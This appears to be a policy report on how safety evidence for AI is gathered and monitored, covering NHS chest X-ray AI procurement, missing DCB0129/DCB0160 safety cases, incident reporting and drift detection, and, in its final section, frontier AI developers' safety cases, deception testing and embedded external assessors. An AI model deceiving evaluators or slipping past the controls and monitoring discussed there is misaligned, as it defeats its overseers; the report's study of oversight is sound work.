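| NHS England's plan | November 2023 | From December 2023 |
| First network | March 2024 | September–December 2024 |
| Second network | September 2024 | January 2025 |
| Third network | May 2024 | July–December 2024 |

Across the programme, 24 of the 66 trusts were using the software by November 2024, and 43 by June 2025. One network lead described a two-year contract and worried that deploying too slowly would waste the opportunity. A trust that takes nine months to go live under such a contract has only 15 months left to use the product and find out whether it works.

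Unsuccessful suppliers caused part of the delay by sending every network queries, which ranged from requests for feedback to accusations of bias and legal challenges. Contracting took several more weeks because networks could not sign on behalf of their trusts. IT staff then often had to connect the software separately at each trust, since trusts used different imaging systems. One network had already moved all its trusts to the same system and avoided most of this work.

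Local approvals were also slow, but approval came faster at the trust whose clinical safety officer reviewed the hazards in a project meeting. This was observed and not just an interviewee's opinion, but it is a single case, and the researchers do not report how much time the meeting saved. The meeting probably helped because the officer could question the supplier and the radiologists directly instead of waiting for written answers. However, an officer who sits with the project team may start to feel pressure to meet its deadline. A trust could reduce that risk by letting the officer refuse approval in the meeting and report to someone outside the project.

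Project managers also seem to have mattered. Interviewees said that trusts with one made faster progress, while elsewhere radiographers and radiologists managed the project on top of their normal work. One radiographer said that the team was "making it up as we're going along". Six networks stressed the value of a clinical champion, a respected clinician who promotes the project and gets it through local approvals. One network let a trust join only if it named a champion. Good evidence may never reach the right committee without a champion's enthusiasm, although that enthusiasm is not itself evidence that the software works.

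### Which evidence changed a decision?

The table groups the programme's evidence by the effect it had. The last column gives the basis for each judgement, because a written score is stronger evidence of a decision than someone's recollection of it.

| Evidence | Effect on the decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with device, data protection and security rules | Required; determined who could bid, but could not separate the bidders | Programme rules |
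| Written answers on quality | Consulted; probably decided most contests | Scoring summaries |
| Price | Consulted; may have decided a minority of contests | Scoring summaries |
| Equality and inclusion | Required and scored; rarely changed the choice | Interviews |
| Records of local safety incidents | Influenced which functions networks wanted | Interviews and documents |
| Baseline data on the service | Required before NHS England released funds; no reported effect on the choice of product | Programme rules and interviews |
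| Hazard review | Required; led one trust to keep a log of trained staff | Observation and documents |

The hazard review is the clearest case of safety evidence changing what a hospital did, although it affected how the trust used the product and not whether the trust bought it. However, a radiologist who led one network complained that the safety sign-off went through many committees and that at the end "there's no change to actually what we're doing".

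That complaint deserves some weight, because a review that never changes anything takes up staff time and delays any benefit to patients. But a project leader may not notice every change that a review causes. Reviews can also be worthwhile even if only one in 20 finds a serious problem, though the other 19 project leaders will reasonably say that theirs was a waste of time.

Interviewees had a similar complaint about the baseline data. NHS England wanted figures such as reporting times and numbers of cancers so that it could compare them with later results. Seven networks struggled to supply them quickly, often because the data were in separate systems that the trust could not link. One project manager thought trusts would never want to measure some of the figures again. The requirement was still sensible, since nobody can reconstruct a proper baseline after the software goes live. But a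 trust that collects data only to get its funding released is unlikely to use them to decide whether to keep the product.

### What happened after the software went live

Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026) reports results from the evaluation's later phase. Where the researchers could measure it, the AI had prioritised about 90% of the images that were highly suspicious for cancer. Suspected cancers were also more likely than less urgent images to get a report within 24 hours. This shows that the prioritisation worked as intended, but not how much the AI sped up reporting, because suspected cancers are likely to get attention anyway.

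The number of patients sent for further tests rose in some trusts and fell in others, and the researchers could not clearly explain why. Outcomes were better in trusts without a major shortage of CT capacity.

The researchers found the AI cost-effective, with lower overall costs and better health than in the period just before deployment. However, the gain in quality-adjusted life years, which combine length and quality of life, was negligible, and the implementation cost figures had notable gaps because the trusts reconstructed them afterwards. Some networks had also introduced other changes at about the same time, such as new reporting codes. Ramsay and colleagues had warned in their earlier report that some of these changes were already reducing backlogs before the AI started, so readers of a before-and-after comparison could easily mistake those improvements for effects of the software.

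Staff were more positive than the researchers had expected. They found the AI reassuring and valued it as a second check. Their approval helps explain why hospitals keep such tools, but it is weak evidence that patients benefit, because a tool can make staff more confident without making them more accurate.

According to the interview, many trusts were also poorly equipped to monitor the software's effects, but this had apparently not influenced which sites received money. One site had to stop using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt. The funding process could have examined both monitoring capacity and suppliers' finances more closely. A buyer can check a supplier's accounts much more easily than an algorithm, and a contract can at least require a plan for a safe shutdown.

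Eight of the ten networks planned to use AI to prioritise patients. In March 2026, Woznitza and colleagues published the randomised trial that found prioritisation had no significant effect on the time to a lung cancer diagnosis. They advised against using it for X-rays requested by GPs. Less than three months later, the government announced £20 million to extend chest X-ray AI to every English trust by 2029 (Digital Health News, *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS*, 2026).

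The government did not necessarily ignore the trial, because it presented the software as a second reader for radiologists, while the trial tested using it to reorder the queue. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, also stresses that the trial did not change the rest of the care pathway, so faster reports might help a hospital that can offer an immediate CT scan. Still, the trial did not show that using the AI as a second reader improves patients' health, and the government committed to a national rollout before anyone had good evidence that it does.

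### Most digital tools lack the required safety documents

The chest programme had outside money, national support and researchers studying it. A study of all kinds of digital tools in the NHS gives a better idea of how often ordinary purchases come with the required evidence, though it does not count AI separately. In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. They asked how many digital tools each organisation used and how many had safety case reports under DCB0129, the standard for manufacturers, and DCB0160, the standard for deployers.

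| Safety case reports | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Both | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| Deployer's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because different numbers of organisations answered each question. The organisations reported 14,747 deployments, but the 70.1% is based on 8,536 of them, 5,982 of which had neither document. The widely reported figure of more than 10,000 unassured deployments comes from applying that percentage to all 14,747. It is a reasonable estimate, and may be too low if organisations that could not answer also kept worse safety records.

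The study also reports that the median organisation had fully assured 25.6% of its tools, which seems to conflict with the 17.3% in the table. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. An invented example with three organisations shows how:

| Organisation | Tools | Fully assured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| B | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| C | 180 | 18 | 10% |
| All three | 200 | 24 | 12% |

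The median organisation is B, with 25%. But C has most of the tools and assures few of them, so only 12% of all tools are fully assured. In the real data, too, organisations with many tools tended to do worse. The 17.3% is the better estimate of the chance that a given deployment has both documents, while the 25.6% better describes how a typical organisation performs.

Both figures depend on what an organisation counts as a digital tool. Hospital trusts and other care providers each reported between three and 1,115 tools. One organisation counted only its five core patient-record systems. An organisation that lists everything, including old and minor software, will look worse than one that lists only the systems it has already checked. So comparing individual hospitals by these rates would be unfair, and publishing a league table would probably encourage them to count fewer tools.

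Comments that some organisations added to their answers show how required evidence can play no part in a purchase. One wrote that DCB0129 "is not requested as part of the IT procurement process" because suppliers should provide it by default. Another asked suppliers for the documents, found that they had none, and bought their clinical systems anyway.

Several organisations said that many of their tools were older than their safety process. Digital Health News' *NHS trusts warned 'legacy debt' could pose patient safety risk* (2025) reports that a national council of clinical safety officers had issued advice on this backlog and argued that a system that has run for many years without trouble probably carries less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues disagree, and point to a fault in the national breast screening system that lasted nine years and affected 122,000 women. Years of use are some evidence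 of safety because obvious faults tend to surface, but they are poor evidence about faults that nobody would notice, such as a screening invitation that never arrives.

The founder and the head of safety of Curistica, a digital health consultancy, co-wrote the study and may have a commercial interest in more safety work. That interest could have influenced the recommendations, but it does not affect the counts, which came from the NHS organisations themselves. If anything, the counts may be generous, since nobody checked the quality of the safety cases.

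### How many hours do safety officers have?

*Unfit for the future?* (Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up analysis of the same survey that looks for the causes. BMJ Group's summary lists four that reinforce each other: staff understand the standards poorly, oversight is immature, the process for checking tools is ineffective, and hospitals add the safety officer's job to other work. These categories come from short written comments, so they show what organisations said about themselves and cannot establish how much each cause matters. But safety officers had made similar complaints in a 2024 survey, saying that they had too little capacity and that colleagues did not understand the process, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Digital clinical safety in the UK, an open and informed position* (2025).

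Of 211 organisations that responded, 163 reported how much safety officer time they had. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps Threaten NHS Transformation* gives a mean of 1.1 full-time posts and a median of 1.0. NHS trusts averaged 1.3, and integrated care boards, which plan and fund local services, averaged 0.4. Comments suggested that these figures overstate the time available, because most officers also have other duties. In 11 organisations, a senior leader such as the chief nurse held the role, with authority but very little time.

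Trusts reported an average of 107 digital tools. If a full-time officer works 220 days a year, 1.3 posts provide about 286 days, or fewer than three days a year for each tool. In that time the officer has to review the manufacturer's file, run a hazard workshop, write the hospital's safety case and keep it up to date. Many tools are simple and need much less time, but an AI product that affects diagnosis could easily take up the time available for ten tools.

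Roy-Highley and colleagues want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English health services, to enforce the standards. They also propose a recognised career path for safety officers and a system that combines central assessment with local risk management. Hospital leaders seem to lack a reason to care about the standards, and enforcement would give them one. But enforcement alone would probably increase paperwork more than safety, because an officer who has three days per tool and faces an inspection will copy a template. Central assessment looks more promising, since it would leave officers more time for local hazards.

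Thirteen organisations reported full compliance, but eight were integrated care boards, which typically have only a few tools. The largest number of tools in a fully compliant trust was 50, about the same as in a typical trust but less than half the average. Oskrochi and colleagues take the 13 reports as proof that hospitals can meet the standards. The reports show that a medium-sized trust can do so on paper, but not that a trust with several hundred tools could do so with one officer.

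### Local testing in American hospitals

American hospitals have no equivalent documents to count, but surveys show how many test their prediction models locally. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% reported testing models for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias.

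Many hospitals therefore use models without knowing of any local evidence that the models are accurate. The supplier is a likely reason, because 79% of the hospitals with models had some from the company that provides their patient-record system, and staff only have to switch such a model on. Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's first sepsis model before the Michigan researchers published results showing that it performed poorly. This suggests that convenience and trust in a familiar supplier can be enough to persuade a hospital, though a survey of what hospitals use cannot prove why they chose it.

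Hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system were more likely to test AI systems. Hospitals that build models already employ people who can evaluate them, and richer hospitals can afford to hire such people. A small independent hospital is therefore more likely to rely on the supplier's figures, although its patients may differ most from those at the large centres where developers often test their products.

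These answers are self-reported, and "tested" could mean anything from a careful study of thousands of patients to a quick look at a dashboard. The survey figures also do not show what hospitals did with the results. A hospital that found a model inaccurate would count as having tested it whether it switched the model off or kept it running.

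## How are failures found after a system is in use?

Some failures only appear once a system is in daily use. A clinician may notice a mistake and report it, or the hospital may track the system's results and see them getting worse. Device law relies mostly on reports, which work well when a machine visibly breaks but badly when software starts to miss one more cancer in every ten.

### From a missed cancer to a recall

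Suppose the chest X-ray software ranks an image as routine in March, and the radiologist who eventually reads it sees nothing wrong. In November the patient coughs up blood, and a CT scan shows a tumour. The chest physician looks back at the March image and finds the tumour there too.

The physician files a report in the hospital's incident system, probably under "delayed diagnosis". The report may not mention the software, so somebody has to realise that it was involved. If they do, the clinical safety officer checks how the software ranked the image and which version was running, reopens the hazard log and decides whether to suspend the ranking. The hospital also tells the manufacturer.

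The manufacturer investigates whether this was an isolated miss or part of a pattern, such as an update that handles images from one type of machine badly. If it finds a dangerous fault, it has to tell the regulator and correct the product for every customer. In the United States, this correction counts as a recall even if it is only a software patch. The FDA ranks recalls from Class I, where serious harm or death is reasonably likely, to Class III, where harm is unlikely. In Britain, the manufacturer sends its customers a field safety notice, which describes the problem and what they should do.

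The weakest step in finding failures is inside the hospital, where someone has to connect a late diagnosis with the software. If nobody does, the manufacturer and the regulator never hear about it.

### Who must report, and how quickly

The American deadlines are in Part 803 of the federal device regulations. The British ones come from the Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024, which took effect on 16 June 2025 and cut the usual limit from 30 days to 15.

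| Who reports what | United States | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer: urgent threat to public health | 5 working days, if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm | 2 days |
| Manufacturer: death or unexpected serious harm | 30 days | 10 days |
| Manufacturer: other serious incidents | 30 days, including malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again | 15 days |
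| Hospital: death | 10 working days, to the FDA and the manufacturer | No general legal duty to tell the device regulator |
| Hospital: serious injury | 10 working days, to the manufacturer | No general legal duty to tell the device regulator |

Each deadline starts when the manufacturer or hospital becomes aware of the event, which in the example above could be eight months after the mistake.

American hospitals may report a malfunction that hurt nobody, but they do not have to. This is a significant gap, because near misses are often the earliest warning of a fault. In Britain, the MHRA encourages clinicians and patients to report device problems through its Yellow Card scheme. English trusts also record safety incidents in a separate NHS system, Learn from Patient Safety Events. The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) suggests using the Yellow Card scheme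 and the manufacturers' reporting portal to strengthen surveillance of AI tools.

The 2025 British rules also require manufacturers to plan their surveillance and to write periodic safety reports, every year for devices in Classes IIb and III and every two years for Class IIa. All these duties apply only to medical devices, so a British supplier of an ambient scribe that only summarises consultations has none of them, even if the scribe leaves out an allergy.

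### What the recall and incident records contain

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, had been recalled, a total of 182 times. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls happened within a year of authorisation, which suggests that better testing before sale might have caught many of the faults.

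A low recall rate is only mildly reassuring, because it could mean either that the 94% of devices that were not recalled work well, or that few hospitals use them or check their results.

The FDA's incident database, MAUDE, has similar limits. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports linked to AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023, nearly all of them about a handful of products. Other products probably had problems that went unreported, because their faults were harder to see or their manufacturers were less diligent about reporting.

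Even when a report exists, it may not show whether the AI was at fault. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about devices that contain AI:

| Was the problem related to AI? | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly | 108 | 25% |
| Probably not | 173 | 40% |
| Too little information to tell | 148 | 34% |

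The American Hospital Association points out in a letter to the FDA that the reporting tool only has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths. The association suggests adding fields for whether the algorithm is stable and whether local patients differ from those in the training data. This would help, but a clinician who files a report usually has no way of knowing whether either is true.

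### Why a missed diagnosis rarely counts as a fault

Software that detects cancer with 90% sensitivity misses one cancer in ten even when it works as the manufacturer promised. American rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, so a single missed cancer arguably doesn't count as one. Only the rate of misses can show that something is wrong, but incident reports describe one patient at a time.

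When software misses a tumour on an image that a radiologist also read, investigators will naturally ask why the radiologist missed it, and may stop there. If the software marked nothing, the patient's record may contain no trace of the software, whereas an infusion pump that gave the wrong dose has a log showing the error. The supplier may also have replaced the version that missed the tumour by the time anyone discovers it.

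Hospitals often rely on the human reader to catch such errors. Marcus Schabacker runs ECRI, an American nonprofit that investigates the safety of medical technology. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he warns that requiring reviewers to look at the image doesn't show how often they catch serious errors. The hospital has to define what the reviewer should check and then audit whether the check works. Schabacker also wants hospitals to decide in advance who can take a device offline, and the article adds that they need someone to decide when it is safe to switch back on.

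In August 2026, ECRI (2026) expanded its problem reporting network to collect and investigate AI errors, and Schabacker said in November that reports had begun to arrive. Hospitals may tell an independent body about problems they would hesitate to report to a regulator, but someone still has to notice the problems first.

### How a hospital watches for drift

A hospital can monitor an AI system for drift in its input data, its output, and patient outcomes. The FDA has a research programme on the first two. Its *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes the programme's aim as finding practical ways to detect these changes and understand their causes.

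The easiest checks to run are on the software's inputs. IT staff can count how many images come from each machine, how old the patients are and how many images the software rejects. If a hospital replaces a scanner and rejections triple the following week, the new scanner is the likely cause. But a change in the inputs doesn't necessarily make the software less accurate, so these checks can raise a lot of false alarms.

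Output checks are nearly as easy to run, but they can miss the most dangerous kind of drift, a fall in sensitivity. Suppose a hospital takes 2,000 chest X-rays a month, 20 of which show lung cancer, and the software has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 18 cancers and 198 other images, 216 in total. If specificity falls to 85%, the total rises to 315, and staff will notice. If sensitivity falls to 80%, the total drops only to 214. The monthly total easily varies by about 25 by chance, so nobody could detect a drop of two.

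To detect a fall in sensitivity, the hospital has to compare the software's output with later diagnoses. Someone needs to record how each version of the software ranked each image, link those rankings to biopsy results or the cancer registry, and count the cancers the software did not flag.

Rerunning stored cases, such as the recorded consultations for an ambient scribe, is a much quicker way to find failures caused by changes to the software itself. If the old version flagged 90 of 100 X-rays with confirmed cancer and the new one flags 80 of the same X-rays, the software must have caused the drop. This test can't detect drift caused by new patients or new scanners.

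### How long does it take to notice?

At 90% sensitivity, the software in this example would miss an average of two of the 20 cancers each month. At 80%, it would miss four. That would be a serious deterioration, but one month with four misses is weak evidence of it, because the hospital would see four or more misses in about 13% of months even if sensitivity had stayed at 90%.

The table shows how many cancers the hospital needs to check. Each alarm level is the lowest number of misses that keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5% for a single check. The last column gives the chance of an alarm if sensitivity has fallen to 80%. The figures come from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of misses.

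| Cancers checked | Time for one hospital | Time for five hospitals | Expected misses at 90% | Expected misses at 80% | Alarm level | Chance of detecting the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 month | 6 days | 2 | 4 | 5 | 37% |
| 40 | 2 months | 12 days | 4 | 8 | 8 | 56% |
| 60 | 3 months | 18 days | 6 | 12 | 11 | 68% |
| 100 | 5 months | 1 month | 10 | 20 | 16 | 87% |
| 200 | 10 months | 2 months | 20 | 40 | 28 | 99% |

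A single hospital therefore needs about five months to have a good chance of distinguishing the fall from random variation, and by then the software will have missed about ten extra cancers. Radiologists read every image, so they will catch some of these, but later than if the software had flagged them.

If the hospital checked every month with an alarm level of five misses, it would detect the fall after about three months on average. But even if nothing were wrong, it would have a 41% chance of at least one false alarm each year, and staff who have investigated two false alarms will probably take the third less seriously. Control charts that add up small excesses from month to month can improve on this, although they are still limited by the small number of cases.

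Real delays are longer because a diagnosis takes time. In the British trial of X-ray prioritisation, the median time from X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis was about six weeks. Cancers that both the radiologist and the software missed can take much longer to be diagnosed, so early counts leave them out and make sensitivity look better than it is. To find them sooner, the hospital could have a second radiologist re-read each month's 1,784 unflagged X-rays, but this would find at most a couple of extra cancers.

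Five hospitals that pool their results can gather 100 cancers in one month instead of five. This works well when all of them have the same problem, such as a faulty update, but badly when the cause is local. If a new scanner reduces sensitivity to 80% at one hospital and the other four are unaffected, the group should expect 12 misses in 100 cancers instead of ten. The pooled alarm would have only about a 14% chance of going off. Hospitals should therefore pool their data but also break the results down by site, machine and software version.

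### Who pays for monitoring?

Manufacturers pay for the surveillance that device law requires of them. The hospital usually pays for its own monitoring, including the analyst who links the records and the radiologist who reviews the misses, unless its contract provides otherwise. The business case may include only the licence fee, leaving no budget for this work.

The AHA suggests that the FDA could require manufacturers to do more, from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance, depending on the device's risk. But MedTech Dive reports that AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, considers existing quality-system rules robust enough and warns that duplicate requirements could harm both safety and innovation. According to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, the controls under those rules include feedback, complaint handling,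 the control of faulty products and post-market surveillance.

Complaint handling can only find failures that someone complains about. In the example above, sensitivity could fall by ten percentage points for months without producing a complaint, because each missed cancer looks like an ordinary miss. The industry's concern about duplication is still reasonable, and a tool that measures the angle of a bone may not need the same surveillance as one that looks for strokes.

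Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, explains that section 522 of the main American medical device law lets the FDA order a manufacturer to collect data on a device already on sale. The FDA has said that this authority is limited and that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much. Coleman proposes concentrating surveillance on devices whose output gives objective grounds for concern. That would save money, but finding those grounds already requires monitoring data.

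There is a good case for funding at least some monitoring centrally. A hospital that discovers a faulty update protects patients at every other hospital that uses the product, but it pays the full cost of finding it. Each hospital therefore has a reason to monitor too little and hope that another will find the problem.

### The National Commission's proposals

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes the main ones.

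The commission's most novel proposal is staged authorisation, which it compares to the L-plates that British learner drivers put on their cars. A new AI model would go into use early, under close supervision and tight limits. The manufacturer would get fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe and effective in practice. For a chest X-ray tool, this might mean a year at five hospitals where radiologists read every image on the same day, followed by permission to sell it more widely.

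The commission also wants monitoring to continue for as long as a device is in use. The existing periodic reports could be a starting point, but one every two years would be far too infrequent for software that changes every few months. A useful performance report would probably come at least quarterly and give the number of cases, misses and false alarms for each version and type of machine. The public should also be able to look up a particular device's safety information, including adverse incidents.

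One of the three chapters in MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) is about "system-wide responsibility and safe management". For monitoring, shared responsibility means somebody has to combine the supplier's output with the hospital's diagnoses. If the contract doesn't specify who does this, the supplier and the hospital may each assume the other is doing it.

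The recommendations also include stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. Penalties could make manufacturers take reporting deadlines more seriously, but could also discourage them from looking for problems they would have to report. A regulator could reduce that risk by punishing missing or late data more heavily than disappointing results.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), which sets out early priorities and first steps for each. National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* (2026) describes the plan as a move away from relying on one-off approvals. For now, hospitals and manufacturers still work under the 2025 surveillance rules, because acceptance does not itself change legal duties.

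### Two attempts to build the missing system

The MHRA also opened the third phase of its AI Airlock on 6 October. The Airlock is a regulatory sandbox, where companies and regulators work through difficult cases together before the regulator writes general rules. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock*, 11 innovators took part in the first two phases. The third phase has funding for several years and focuses on surveillance after sale and oversight throughout a device's life. Academics and developers of related tools can apply as well as device manufacturers, which makes sense because a good monitoring method may come from someone who doesn't sell the device.

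The second phase, which received 51 applications and selected seven, included work on change control plans and surveillance. MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* concluded that controlled testing does not represent real-world performance well enough, and that manufacturers should design their monitoring from the start. The advice also applies to buyers, because a hospital that waits until the software is in use to decide how to count missed cancers may find that nobody saved the software's rankings.

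ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that the US FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in real use. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) adds that ECRI will set up an advisory group of American hospitals, analyse more than 12 months of data, and publish dashboards and evaluation reports. ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so results are unlikely before 2028 if data collection starts after that.

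The scheme could pool enough cases to detect changes that no single hospital would see, but its value will depend on which hospitals join. Large academic centres are the most likely to volunteer because they already have analysts and well-organised data. But drift may be worse at small hospitals that have neither, and it is certainly harder to spot there.

### Should products reach patients earlier in return for closer monitoring?

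Staged authorisation rests on the same exchange that the FDA raised in its paper on generative AI. The best argument for it is that some failures appear only in use. For example, no test set shows how radiologists will respond to the software at the end of a night shift.

Limiting the number of sites also limits the harm. Suppose a new X-ray tool has 80% sensitivity instead of the 90% its manufacturer expected. At five hospitals with 20 cancers a month each, it would miss ten more cancers a month than expected. At 100 such hospitals, it would miss 200 more. The five hospitals could probably detect the problem from one month of confirmed cancers, so the wider release would cause much more harm and wouldn't be needed to find the fault.

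The objection is that monitoring has been the weakest part of the system so far. Many trusts in the NHS chest programme were poorly equipped to measure the effects of their software, even with national funding. The US Department of Veterans Affairs had no category for AI in its incident reports. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, called the NHS's capacity to implement and monitor AI "the real test" in the MHRA's announcement of the commission's report. Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI for the NHS, supports continuous monitoring and reports that performance can change in routine use. Shuaib has a commercial interest in saying so, but the sepsis studies also found large differences in performance between hospitals.

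This objection is strong enough to rule out earlier access based only on a promise of monitoring. If regulators relaxed pre-sale tests in 2027 and hospitals were still learning to monitor in 2029, patients would have less protection than they do now. The objection is weaker against a small first stage with monitoring already in place.

A regulator could make the exchange safer by having the first authorisation expire after, say, 12 months unless the manufacturer had submitted results for an agreed number of confirmed cases. Manufacturers might fairly object that hospitals hold the diagnoses, so a good product could lose its authorisation because a hospital was slow to send data. The regulator could meet this objection by approving only sites that have already agreed to supply the data, have the staff to do it and have shown in shadow mode that their record linkage works.

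## Which hospital practices could developers of frontier AI adopt?

Frontier AI developers already write documents that a hospital's safety officer would recognise, and two of them have recently let outside assessors work in their offices. Most of this is voluntary, and each company largely decides what to test, who checks the results and how much to publish.

### How developers assure their models now

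A developer's safety framework is a published policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. For example, a framework might require tighter security for any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared these frameworks in December 2025 and described the elements they share. The frameworks serve a similar purpose to the limits on acceptable risk in a hospital's risk management plan, but each developer sets its own limits.

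A system card describes the tests a company ran on a new model and their results. In a risk report, the company makes a case for how much danger its models pose at a given date. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, produces a system card with each release and a risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

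OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, has begun to write safety cases for frontier training. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four arguments that a developer could make in such a document. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it are strong enough to prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one. If AI becomes much more powerful, the developer might also rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

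Inability is probably the easiest of these arguments to test, but it gets weaker as models improve. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. The model had scored so well on most of the relevant tests that they could no longer show its limits, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. These staff know the work well, but they are few and were judging their own employer's model.

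Outside organisations run tests too. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent tests of GPT-5, including tests for deception and hacking ability. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the most severe risks may arise while the company uses the model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use, and nobody can test those procedures by sending questions to a finished model.

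### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research as assessors. The table gives the terms for three of these arrangements. It draws on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the quotations in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

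| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Like an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and safety case documents |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
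| Other limits on publication | No veto for Anthropic | No use of what employees say without OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds separate proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. This right is useful, but readers would still not learn that the system was off.

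The restriction on Transluce is more serious because the public knows least about models that only the company uses. However, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive Transluce's findings without redactions.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz considers the assessors good choices and is glad the pilot exists, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

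Gyges (2026) argues more broadly, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR has too few staff, that it has no authority Anthropic cannot revoke, and that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which METR discloses. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) adds that the companies choose their assessors and that both had sought significant control over what assessors could publish.

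These are good reasons not to treat an embedded assessor as a regulator, but the assessor can still be useful, as METR showed when it publicly disagreed with Anthropic on an important point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Hospitals rarely get a comparable public second opinion on a supplier's safety case.

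The arrangements could still change at any time. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for assessors' access or reporting and no settled way to fund them. Developers can also turn assessors away. Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing. Illinois will limit this choice from 2028, under the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

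### A safety officer who can refuse

In England, a clinical safety officer is a registered clinician who owes patients a duty independent of their employer. An officer who knowingly signs a false safety case could lose the right to practise as well as their job, so a manager who wants a signature cannot promise full protection.

Frontier developers have people and committees with some of the same functions. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer was responsible for approving decisions about training and release. OpenAI has the board committee that will receive Transluce's findings. But AI safety has no professional register, so usually only the company can impose a professional penalty on an officer who signs something misleading.

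A register would take years to build, since people would first have to agree on qualifications and a code of conduct. A developer could sooner adopt rules that require the officer's signature before any release or wide internal use of a new model, allow only the board to dismiss the officer, and require every refusal to sign to be sent to the outside assessor. The officer should also hold no shares in the company. Anthropic already expects this of its evaluators, and an officer has even more reason to sign if delaying a release would reduce the value of their savings.

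An overly cautious officer with a veto could hold up a useful model on weak evidence. The board could keep the power to overrule the officer if it had to give the assessor its reasons in writing. An officer at a frontier developer would also need enough staff to check the evidence before signing. In English hospitals, the average organisation has only about one full-time post to cover all its digital tools.

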